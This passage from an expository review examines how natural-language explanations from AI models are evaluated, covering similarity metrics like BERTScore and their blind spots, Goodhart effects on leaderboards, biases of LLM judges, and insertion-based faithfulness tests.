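An overall rating can hide which qualities a score follows. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a method that rewrites a language model's first attempt at an explanation to make it more complete and less wordy. Three raters graded explanations from 1 to 3 on several qualities, including grammar, sufficiency (whether the explanation says why this output goes with this input) and conciseness.

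They report that BLEU and BERTScore were consistent with the ratings for grammar but often disagreed with those for sufficiency and conciseness. Many explanations with low BLEU scores got good marks from people. BERTScore had the same problem to a lesser degree. Their averages for ECQA, the set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, show what this can do to a comparison of systems:

| System | BERTScore | BLEU-4 | Grammar | Sufficiency | Conciseness |
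|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on human explanations | 87.7 | 11.2 | 2.94 | 2.40 | 1.84 |
| OPT-13B, first attempt | 84.4 | 3.2 | 2.88 | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| OPT-13B, rewritten | 85.0 | 2.8 | 2.97 | 2.17 | 2.59 |
| OPT-13B, extracts only | 84.8 | 3.8 | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.75 |

Rewriting improved all three human ratings, with conciseness rising by almost a full point on a two-point scale. BERTScore rose by only 0.6, and BLEU-4 fell, so BLEU-4 ranked the two versions in the opposite order from the human raters.

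Even the finding about grammar is uncertain. The method in the last row, which cuts pieces out of the first attempt, had by far the worst grammar, yet it scored higher than the intact first attempt on both BERTScore and BLEU-4. People rated only a sample, while the automatic scores cover the whole test set, but the gap in grammar is too large for that difference to matter much. The other three systems all have nearly perfect grammar, as current models normally do, which leaves little variation for a metric to track. To the extent that the older correlations came from separating clumsy sentences from fluent ones, they will be of little help in evaluating current models.

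### Ranking systems and ranking single explanations

ExBAN and e-ViL report correlations only for single explanations. Researchers more often want to know which of two systems explains better. A score that correlates weakly with human ratings can be good enough for that, because averaging over many explanations reduces random errors.

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, and one system's explanations are better than another's by 0.3 standard deviations on average. Their scores then differ by an average of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations. If we compare one explanation from each system, the better system's explanation scores higher about 53% of the time. With 1,000 explanations from each, the standard error of the difference between the average scores is √(2/1000) ≈ 0.045 standard deviations, and the better system has the higher average about 98% of the time.

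Averaging only works if the errors are unrelated to the system. A system that has learned the phrasing of the references scores slightly higher on every item, and averaging doesn't remove that advantage. In the table above, GPT-2 has by far the highest similarity scores, and it is the only system that learned from ECQA's human explanations. Its explanations were the most sufficient of the four but much less concise than the rewritten ones.

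The e-ViL results allow a small check of whether BERTScore ranks models as people do. On VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, the model with the highest BERTScore was also the one people rated best. On VCR, people rated the same model best, at 65.1 out of 100, and another model third, at 58.5, but the third-placed model had the higher BERTScore, 79.4 to 79.0, and the highest overall. The rank correlations between BERTScore and human ratings on the three datasets are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Four models are too few for precise estimates, but the agreement looks stronger than it does for single explanations.

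Kayser and colleagues also trained a version of one model that never received the image. On e-SNLI-VE, its BERTScore was 81.1, equal to that of the version given some information about the image and higher than the scores of two models that processed the image itself. It scored well because it had learned what explanations in this dataset usually sound like.

In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) gave several e-SNLI models extra knowledge about the world and found that this could raise BLEU. They then had crowd workers judge seven systems and the original human explanations on 100 sentence pairs, with 500 ratings per system. The raters said whether the label was correct, whether the explanation was correct and grammatical, and whether it included the common sense needed for the question.

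The systems differed by up to 10.2 points in BLEU and 0.31 in BLEURT, but the pairs with the largest gaps did not differ significantly in any of the human ratings. This doesn't show that people found the systems equally good, since yes-or-no answers can miss moderate differences. Ratings of explanation correctness differed significantly in only two comparisons, and both agreed with BLEU, with a system that scored 27.1 rated higher than two that scored about 19.7. But the system with the highest BLEU score, 29.0, had no significant advantage in correctness ratings.

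The human explanations, written by crowd workers, ranked in the lower half against the models' on all four questions, even though they are the references and would get a perfect similarity score. Once models write about as well as the crowd workers did, matching the crowd workers' text more closely no longer makes an explanation better.

### When the score becomes the target

A measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target, which economists call Goodhart's law. A similarity score may follow quality reasonably well among systems not built to maximize it. But once developers start choosing whatever raises the score, including changes that don't help readers, the old correlation no longer applies.

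Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, looked for this effect on the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Systems explain their answers by selecting sentences from Wikipedia, and an explanation's score depends on its overlap with the sentences people selected. The score doesn't use embeddings, so the exact figures do not carry over to BERTScore. The leaderboard's main score, joint-F1, also includes whether the answer is right.

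The researchers tested ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that gives the right answer with random sentences. Each of 75 people used one system for 25 questions. They rated how much the explanations helped them decide whether the answer was correct (utility) and understand how the system had reached it (consistency). Afterwards, they rated the system's usability.

Agreement here is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For joint-F1, τ was 0.56 with consistency, 0.50 with usability and 0.37 with utility. For the overlap of the selected sentences alone, τ was 0.32 with consistency and 0.35 with utility. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.35 means the two measures order about two pairs in three the same way.

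To see whether the correlation between scores and human ratings had changed, they calculated it for systems submitted within successive 12-month windows from January 2019 to January 2022. It fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative, as Goodhart's law predicts. The decline is suggestive but not conclusive, because ten real systems spread over three years leave only a few per window. Leading systems on an established leaderboard also tend to have very similar scores, and correlations shrink when there is little difference to measure, even if nobody has exploited the metric.

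Researchers can optimize for a score even without a leaderboard. Kayser and colleagues chose the training settings for their own models using a combination of BERTScore and several word-overlap metrics, because having people rate every setting would have cost too much. This was reasonable, but it meant the scores had already influenced the explanations that the researchers later used to test those scores.

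Joint-F1 matched human ratings for some of the artificial systems but not for others. Three of them gave random answers, random sentences or both. Their joint-F1 was 0.02 or less, and people rated their usability at 16 to 23 out of 100, compared with 68 to 98 for the real systems. Another artificial system gave the right answers with exactly the sentences people had selected, so its joint-F1 was 1.00, but people rated it only 83, lower than seven of the ten real systems. One more showed the right answer with every available sentence, about 41 on average. Its joint-F1 was 0.12, but people rated it 86. With five raters per system, the difference between 83 and 86 is too small to be meaningful, so people rated these two systems about equally usable despite the large difference in joint-F1.

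### Are human ratings the right standard?

The studies so far treat human ratings as the ground truth that a score should match. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations that people rate highly are also more useful to another model.

They trained two versions of GPT-2 to explain answers. One only wrote explanations, while the other also learned to predict labels. A separate BERT model then received the question, a possible answer and the explanation, and had to judge whether the answer was right. Three of the researchers rated 200 examples from each dataset with yes-or-no questions, including whether the explanation was factually correct and whether it gave valid reasoning for the label. The results for ECQA were:

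| Measure | Explanations only | Explanations and labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.311 | 0.250 |
| Factually correct | 44% | 33% |
| Valid reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| Adds new information | 13% | 21% |
| BERT's accuracy with these explanations | 46.0% | 46.8% |

The model that only wrote explanations scored clearly higher on both BERTScore and human ratings, which is some support for using BERTScore to rank systems. But BERT did equally well with either model's explanations once it had trained on explanations of the same kind. Both sets improved its accuracy, which was 33.8% without any explanation.

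Kunz and colleagues suggest that the lower-rated explanations helped by adding material, even when it was false. In one example, the question is how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts that he knew were fake, and the proposed answer is "painful memories". The better-rated model's explanation, that painful memories are not a feeling, is sensible but only reuses words from the question and answer. The other model produced an irrelevant sentence about a person who fears being embarrassed. This explains nothing to a human reader, but the word "embarrassed" may have helped BERT by pointing to a better answer.

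The raters could be right despite this result, because they judged whether the reasoning was valid, and a classifier can benefit from a stray word that no person would call a reason. The models were also small even by the standards of 2022, and on e-SNLI the explanations lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.8% to about 86.5%. Still, the study shows that explanations can be good in more than one way, so a metric that matched people's ratings perfectly could still be a poor guide to which explanations help with a task.

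Raters also agreed least about the human-written explanations, which were supposed to be the best. For validity on e-SNLI, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65 and 0.54 for the two models' explanations but −0.06 for the human ones. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same dataset, with an alpha of 0.36 for human explanations and 0.62 for a language model's first attempts. This is partly because alpha corrects for chance agreement. When nearly every explanation is acceptable, raters would often agree by chance, so even a few disagreements lower alpha sharply. As models improve, it therefore becomes harder to collect ratings consistent enough to test a metric against.

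### Using similarity scores as a coarse filter

Similarity scores still have a practical use. In e-ViL, human ratings cost $108 to $117 per model per dataset. At those rates, a team comparing 50 training settings on three datasets would spend more than $16,000 on ratings, but it could calculate BERTScore for all of them at very little cost.

The scores are most dependable when the differences are large. They can show that a change in training has made a system produce nonsense, or that one of two similar systems is now much worse than the other. A team can use them to narrow 50 settings to three or four and then ask people to compare those. In their leaderboard study, Schuff and colleagues recommend checking any such score against human ratings for the intended users, since a score that works for researchers may not work for schoolchildren. They also recommend repeating the check as systems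 change.

A low score is a poor reason to discard an individual explanation. Raters in ExBAN and the study by Li and colleagues rated some explanations highly even though their automatic scores were low. In the loan example, a filter that required a cosine similarity of 0.8 would discard the postcode explanation, which is the only faithful one.

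## What do similarity scores miss, and can an LLM judge do better?

Correlations with human ratings show that similarity scores are often wrong, but they don't show which faults the scores miss. Researchers have tested this by scoring texts with known faults, such as nonsense, reversed conclusions and altered numbers.

### Nonsense with a high score

*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) compared medical explanations from language models with reference explanations, using the cosine similarity of their BERT embeddings. One reference recommended morphine for acute pain in patients with a certain kind of heart attack. An empty text scored 0.31 against it, "If you were a chatbot, how would you respond?" scored 0.46, and "I have compiled the results of my search as follows:" scored 0.60.

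An empty text still gets a score because BERT adds markers to the start and end of every text, and these markers have vectors. Shailya and colleagues attribute the high scores to the large number of dimensions. That can't be the whole reason, because two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to right angles. A likelier cause is that BERT's vectors share a large component. Suppose every text's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, which is at right angles to the shared part and to every other text's individual part. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of (3×3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.9.

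This floor varies a great deal between texts, so researchers can't correct for it by measuring it once and subtracting a constant, the idea behind BERTScore's baseline. One garbled output, which included the words "I will be able to /Kubernetes lesson", scored 0.88 against a reference about rib fractures and opioids. Another garbled output scored 0.32. Subtracting a constant would leave the first one looking like a good explanation. With its score of 0.88, it would also pass the 0.8 filter that discards the postcode explanation.

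### Reversed conclusions and wrong numbers

Reversing an explanation's meaning usually changes few of its words. In the loan example, the negation adds "not" to the officer's sentence. Suppose each of the other ten words matches a word in the original with a cosine similarity of 1, and the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.6. BERTScore's precision is then 10.6/11 ≈ 0.96 and its recall is 1, so the explanation with the opposite meaning has an F1 of 0.98.

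*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) found the same weakness in longer texts. The researchers gave language models the abstracts of medical studies and asked for the conclusion that a meta-analysis of those studies should reach. In one condition, they negated the factual claims in every abstract. The models based their answers on the false evidence and wrote coherent, false conclusions. The researchers scored these conclusions against the published ones with BERTScore and had three large language models grade them from 0 to 5. The table shows the averages for five of the seven models tested.

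| Model | BERTScore, correct abstracts | BERTScore, negated abstracts | Grade, correct abstracts | Grade, negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

For five of the seven models, BERTScore was slightly higher with the negated abstracts. It also stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 when the models had no abstracts and relied on memory, even though the grades clearly fell. So BERTScore barely reflected any difference in quality between these conclusions, not just the differences caused by negation.

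Numbers cause a similar problem. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used BERTScore to compare "Revenue increased by 4%" with two sentences that gave different figures. The score was 0.964 for 3.56% and 0.976 for 40%, so the figure ten times too large scored higher. BERT's tokenizer splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", which leaves extra pieces with no good match in the other sentence. "4" and "40" are one token each, and greedy matching pairs them. Huang and colleagues think the shared digit makes their vectors similar. In a loan explanation, this could hide a decisive error, since debts of 40% of income might justify a refusal but debts of 4% would not.

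The researchers then changed numbers in thousands of sentences from company filings, news and social media. When they made several versions of a sentence, each with a number changed at random, BERTScore ranked the version with the closest number above the one with the most distant number in 92% of cases. This fell to 83% with subtler changes, such as an extra decimal place. In a harder test, they compared changes in two different sentences, and the smaller change had to get the higher similarity. BERTScore passed 67% of the time with random changes and 48% with subtler ones, where guessing would give 50%. A version of BERT trained further on financial text did no better.

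The 48% may exaggerate the problem because the researchers measured the size of a change by the numeral without its unit. "110 million" and "0.11 billion" therefore count as far apart although they are the same amount, and a metric that scored them as equal would be penalized.

### Reasons with no basis in the input

Similarity scores compare the explanation with the reference, not with the input, so they cannot detect that a model has made something up. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, showed this with e-UG, a model from the e-ViL study of explanations about images. In e-UG, one network processes the image and the text and chooses a label. A second network, GPT-2, uses information from the first to write the explanation. Ambsdorf trained a version in which GPT-2 received only the text and the label, so it had no access to the image.

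Without the image, the model's BERTScore on e-SNLI-VE fell only from 81.6 to 81.2, and its METEOR score stayed at about 19.2. On VQA-X, both scores rose slightly. The e-ViL paper had already reported that a model without the image could score well, but Ambsdorf also looked at what such a model wrote. In one example, the image shows someone riding a horse, and the hypothesis is "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette." The full model explained that a person cannot do both at once. The model without the image wrote that nobody can be at a diner and a restaurant at the same time.

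The second explanation is false and has nothing to do with the horse, but it follows a common pattern in the crowd workers' explanations. Ambsdorf noticed such inventions by reading examples but did not count them, so their frequency is unknown.

Another version gave GPT-2 only the label, so it wrote the same kind of sentence for every contradiction, such as "A man cannot be sitting and standing at the same time." Its METEOR score on e-SNLI-VE was 8.8, less than half the full model's, but its BERTScore was still 75.0. A reader who did not know BERTScore's floor could easily mistake the gap between 75.0 and 81.6 for a modest difference in quality.

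### What a cosine depends on

The fault in these examples could lie with particular encoders or with cosine similarity itself. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that in some simple models the cosine between two embeddings can be arbitrary.

Their models recommend items such as films. Each user and each film has a vector, and the model predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors, which is the cosine without the division by the vectors' lengths. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (6, 2). The dot products are 6 + 2 = 8 and 6 − 2 = 4, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the first number in every film's vector by 3 and divide the first number in every user's vector by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (2, 2). The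 dot products are still 8 and 4, so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine between the films is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Whether training allows this depends on how it keeps the numbers small. The model approximates a table of data X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the film vectors. One common method adds a penalty of λ‖ABᵀ‖² to the model's error. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

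(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ABᵀ

so stretching the vectors by D changes neither the error nor the penalty, and training has no reason to prefer one set of cosines to another. In a model with as many dimensions as films, one choice of D even gives every pair of different films a cosine of 0. Another common penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), applies to the two sets of vectors separately and allows only one set of cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether that set is the best measure of similarity.

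The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because their training combines several such penalties, but they did not test this. The general warning still applies to deep encoders, whose cosines aren't guaranteed to measure similarity if training never used them. This includes the cosines behind BERTScore, because BERT learned mainly by filling in missing words. One remedy Steck and colleagues suggest is to train the encoder on cosines directly, which removes the freedom to stretch the vectors. BERT's cosines still contain some information, since they correlate weakly but positively with human ratings.

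Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine similarity between BERT embeddings underestimates how similar frequent words are in meaning. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, though not always with the same meaning, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They counted a cosine above 0.8 as "same meaning" because that threshold best fitted human judgements. In the tenth of the pairs with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold.

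The likely cause is that BERT spreads the vectors of a frequent word over a larger region, so two uses of it tend to be further apart. A simple correction for word frequency hardly helps. When the researchers added frequency to a formula that predicts human similarity ratings from the cosine, the share of variance explained rose from 44.3% to 44.6%. They studied words, not whole texts, but BERTScore adds up cosines between words. An explanation written in everyday language for a loan applicant or a patient may therefore score lower than an equally good one in technical terms.

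### Checking for key terms and contradictions

Some remedies keep the similarity score and add a check for a particular fault. Shailya and colleagues use a program that recognizes medical terms and multiply the cosine by a weight:

weight = (terms in both texts / terms in the candidate)^0.2

The garbled text about Kubernetes contains no medical terms, so its weight is 0 and its score drops from 0.88 to 0. But the exponent is so small that a candidate with only one of its ten medical terms in the reference still gets a weight of 0.1^0.2 ≈ 0.63. Leaving out terms from the reference doesn't lower the weight, because the formula divides by the number of medical terms in the candidate. An explanation that advises against opioids for rib fractures could get the full weight of 1, since it names the right drug and injury.

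One fallback is to ask a larger language model to write a question that the explanation would answer, then compare it with the original question. This caught a reply that began "I am a digital assistant for healthcare professionals". The reply had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the reference, but the question written from it scored only 0.39 against the original question, which was about a patient's pain relief. A reversed explanation would pass this check too, because it answers the same question.

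Entailment checks are better suited to catching reversed meanings. A classifier trained on sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI can compare the reference with the candidate. In the loan example, it should find that the reference entails the paraphrase and contradicts the negation. Running the classifier in both directions can also expose vagueness, because a refusal over high debts implies a refusal over the applicant's finances, but not vice versa.

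Such classifiers also make mistakes. Networks trained on such pairs can learn to treat negative words as a sign of contradiction, and one that has done so might wrongly reject "refused because she does not earn enough for her debts", which agrees with the officer. Even a perfect classifier would give no credit to the postcode explanation, the only faithful candidate, because the officer's explanation does not entail it.

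### Grading with a language model

A language model can check for all these faults at once if its instructions describe them. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge and its list of criteria a rubric. Three such judges produced the grades in the MedMeta table by comparing each conclusion with the published one. They gave the conclusions from negated abstracts about 1 point and the others between 2.5 and 3.2, so they detected the reversals that BERTScore missed.

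Ha and colleagues checked these grades against those of nine people with medical or biological training. The correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the model and condition, and the average grades of judges and people differed by at most 0.31 points. Individual grades differed more. The researchers report limits of agreement, a range expected to contain 95% of the differences:

mean difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences)

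The range was −1.18 to 1.46 points for one model and −1.42 to 2.04 for another. Most models averaged between 2 and 3 points, so a single grade can easily be wrong by as much as the difference between a weak conclusion and a good one. This comparison covered only conclusions from correct abstracts or from memory. Nobody checked the judges' grades for the negated abstracts against human grades, though a reversal should be easy to spot with the published conclusion at hand.

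LLM judges can do much worse in specialized fields. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether passages extracted from human-rights cases were sufficient to explain a predicted outcome. Their chance-corrected agreement with a legal expert was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are uncertain because they are based on only 30 documents.

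Judges also make odd individual errors. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system correctly answered a question about which kind of dragon nests in certain coastal mountains and quoted its source. A human reviewer gave the answer 4 points, but the judge gave it 1, the lowest possible grade. The researchers suspect that an extra introductory sentence triggered the judge's check for contradictions. They add that studies of judges, including their own, report agreement with people but not whether a judge's confidence is justified.

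*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with people and technical measures. The explanations came from methods such as SHAP and LIME, which give each input feature a number for its influence on a prediction, and were not self-explanations. The judge, GPT-5.4, rated eight qualities of each explanation from 1 to 7, including clarity, actionability (whether it helps a user decide what to do) and faithfulness.

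In the comparison with people, 48 participants rated four explanations of one prediction about whether a customer would leave a telephone company, scoring each on eight qualities. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the judge's was 0.69 over the resulting 32 pairs. Much of that correlation could arise because people and the judge both rate explanations higher on clarity than on actionability, which doesn't help anyone choose between two explanations. For single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability. With only four items, a random order matches perfectly one time in 24, so these figures are weak evidence of agreement or disagreement.

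The technical measures are more informative about faithfulness. One of them removes features from the input, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how much the model's output changes. If the ranking is faithful, the early removals should change the output most. The judge's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with this measure, but 0.66 to 0.75 with measures of stability, which test whether similar inputs get similar explanations. An explanation can be stable and wrong, however. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also point out that SHAP was generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which could produce the correlation with stability by itself.

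The judge's prompt also named the method behind each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variance in the faithfulness ratings. The judge may partly have been rating SHAP's reputation. The removal measure has flaws too, so the correlation of −0.13 does not prove the ratings were wrong. But the judge could not run the model and had no other way to check whether a ranking was faithful.

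### How explanations sway judges

Many evaluations ask a judge to grade an answer and its explanation together. To see what the explanation does to the verdict on the answer, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges questions about medical images, charts and photographs, each with a proposed answer. They kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. The average results were:

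| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges might have accepted more answers because the explanations helped them recognize correct ones, or because they had become less strict. Cai and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area to its left, and let W and C be the shares of wrong and correct answers that a judge rejects:

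- discrimination: d′ = z(W) − z(C)
- strictness: c = ½ [z(W) + z(C)]

In the table's averages, a plain justification lowers the judges' strictness (c) from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises their discrimination (d′) only from 0.54 to 0.61. Across the individual judges, only the fall in strictness was statistically clear. The judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and would not have revealed the change in strictness on its own.

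Judges accepted more wrong answers because the explanations gave specific support for the answer being judged. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, and the more rhetorical ones had no greater effect. Generic text with no specific content made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

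Fluency does seem to affect text-only judges. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) interrupted chains of thought with four true statements, and all the judges became more likely to call the answer wrong.

Style cannot explain every failure, though. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) looked at 72 solutions by real students that a judge had misgraded by at least two points. The researchers rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning, and the judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by that much. Because the researchers had picked the worst cases, some improvement was likely by chance alone, so the rewriting probably helped very little.

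Warnings in the prompt can help, but not reliably. When Cai and colleagues told judges to decide conservatively, one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 percentage points, while another's fell by 1 point. A judge's stated reasons are not a dependable check either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favored responses labeled as recent or as written by an expert, but almost never mentioned the label when explaining their verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls this rationalization bias and tests for it by changing such cues while keeping the texts the same.

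The judges in the study by Cai and colleagues graded answers, so its figures do not apply directly to grades for explanations. But a judge that becomes less critical when it reads specific, sensible support is poorly suited to detecting a plausible but false explanation. In the loan example, the paraphrase fits the applicant's file and supports the refusal, so a judge that saw only the file, the decision and the explanation would have no reason to mark it down.

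### Checking one automatic score against another

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers validate a new metric by comparing it with an LLM judge. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) did this for a metric meant to measure faithfulness. Five language models graded 100 explanations from 0 to 10, and their average grades had a correlation of 0.92 with the metric. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the metric is valid.

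The judges were given only the input, the model's output and the explanation. They had to grade whether the explanation correctly identified what the model "likely used", which meant guessing what had happened inside the model. Their grades therefore measure how plausible a causal explanation seems to another language model. If the metric and the judges' grades each correlate with plausibility at 0.96 and their remaining errors are uncorrelated, they will correlate with each other at 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92, even if neither is related to faithfulness.

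Suppose instead that the judges are moderately good and their grades have a correlation of 0.5 with true faithfulness. If r is the metric's correlation with the judges and s is the judges' correlation with the truth, the metric's own correlation with the truth must lie within

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

With r = 0.92 and s = 0.5, the range is about 0.12 to 0.80. So even though the two scorers agree closely, the metric could be nearly useless or better than the judges.

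In one of the researchers' own examples, the judges seem to have marked an explanation down for describing bad reasoning, although the model may have reasoned that way. The prompt states that the capital of Chad has just been renamed Canberra, tells the model to use only this information, and asks whether the capital is named Canberra. The model answered "No". According to the explanation, the model had relied on real-world geography. The judges gave the explanation 2.15 out of 10 because it ignored the statement in the prompt, but relying on real-world geography is the most obvious way for a model to arrive at "No".

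Bhatia and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between their method's explanations and the model's own chain of thought. This again compares two accounts of the model, and the chain of thought may itself be unfaithful. Their metric already includes similarity to the chain of thought, so the correlation is not an independent check. They also asked a few people to grade some explanations. These graders gave the Chad explanation 3.3, close to the judges' grade.

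## How can changing the input or the explanation test whether it is faithful?

A similarity score compares a model's explanation with a reference text. Faithfulness depends on whether the explanation matches how the model works, and the score uses no information about that. If two models reach their answers differently but give the same explanation, they get the same score, even though the explanation may be true of only one of them.

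Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use pairs of edited models to check how accurate faithfulness tests are. They edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, but its similarity to any given reference is the same in both cases.

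They write a faithfulness metric as F(x, y, ε, M), where x is the input, y the answer, ε the explanation and M the model. A similarity score is S(ε, r), where r is the reference. A better encoder or more references would make S a better measure of resemblance, but S still wouldn't depend on M. In the loan example, another bank's model might actually refuse the application because of the debts and write the same paraphrase. Both explanations would score 0.96, though only the second bank's would be true.

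### Could resemblance still be weak evidence?

If a model reasons as people do, an explanation that a person would give is probably true of the model. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen when a problem has one natural solution. A competent model may well use that solution, and a model trained to sound like people will describe it. The explanation would then be faithful even if the model had not reported on its own reasoning.

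In that case, however, the assumption about how the model reasons does nearly all the work. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that the bank's model refused the loan for the officer's reason. Suppose also that the model writes something close to the officer's explanation in 95% of cases where it used her reason, and in 90% of cases where it used another, because it has learned what refusals usually sound like. After seeing a close match, the engineer should put the probability at

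0.8×0.95 / (0.8×0.95 + 0.2×0.90) ≈ 0.81

The match has raised it by one percentage point. Resemblance would be informative only if models wrote different explanations when their reasons differed, and checking that requires another kind of test.

The evidence suggests that similarity metrics often fail to detect unfaithful explanations. In Ambsdorf's experiment, for example, BERTScore barely changed when the network that wrote the explanations could no longer use the image. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) proposes testing any metric in a similar way, by withholding most of the input from the explanation generator and seeing whether the score drops. Using similarity to a reference as a measure of faithfulness also assumes that the model reasons as the reference does. This assumption is least safe where explanations matter most, such as when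 people want to monitor models for prejudice or deception, because a model that decided on such grounds would not be reasoning as the reference does.

### Inserting a word

Nobody can look up a model's reasons, but a tester can create one. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, do this by adding words to the input. The adjective check that Yuan and colleagues used is a simple version of their test, which has four steps:

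1. Run the model on the original input and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or short phrase and run the model again.
3. If the answer is the same, try another insertion.
4. If the answer has changed, check whether the new explanation mentions the insertion. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the researchers added "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis, the answer changed to "contradiction", but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

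The researchers tested versions of T5 on e-SNLI and two sets of commonsense questions. They trained another network to generate insertions likely to change the answer, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. Together, the two methods changed the answer for 57 to 67% of test items. When the answer changed, the explanation did not mention the insertion in 49 to 58% of cases on e-SNLI and 74 to 88% on the commonsense questions.

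These figures depend on how hard the testers search, since trying more insertions finds more that change the answer. They therefore don't estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful in general. An explanation may pass only because the testers didn't try a word that would have made it fail. The test also checks the explanation of the altered input, so a failure is only indirect evidence about the explanation of the original input.

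The test can also fail a reasonable explanation. Perhaps "blue" made the model compare the two suits, and the black suit in the premise then decided the answer. An explanation that mentioned only the black suit would be reasonable, but it would fail. Atanasova and colleagues reply that the explanation should still mention the insertion, because adding it changed the answer. They expect such cases to be rare but did not measure them. The test can make the opposite error when the input already contains a sufficient reason for the answer. Adding a second reason then does not change the answer, so the test treats that reason as unimportant even if the model uses it.

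Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the explanations. If the stated reasons were enough for the original answer, the model should give that answer again when given only those reasons. In one e-SNLI case, the model answered "neutral", with the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. With "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it answered "entailment". The test is limited because someone has to turn free text into a valid input. The researchers relied on the fixed phrases common in e-SNLI explanations, but could still build inputs for fewer than half of the items.

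### What counts as a mention?

The insertion test checks whether the explanation mentions an inserted word, and most versions do this by matching strings. Atanasova and colleagues looked for the inserted words themselves. One of them also read 100 cases for each model and found no paraphrases, so string matching was adequate there. But those models had learned to explain from crowd workers who tended to reuse words from the input, whereas current models paraphrase freely.

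*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) ignores capital letters and also compares word stems, so that "joyously" counts as a mention of "joyous". This still misses synonyms. In the loan example, an explanation that blamed "the area she lives in" would get no credit for mentioning the postcode. String matching can also produce false positives. The word "considered" contains "red", and "the color of the suit is irrelevant" contains "color" while denying that it mattered.

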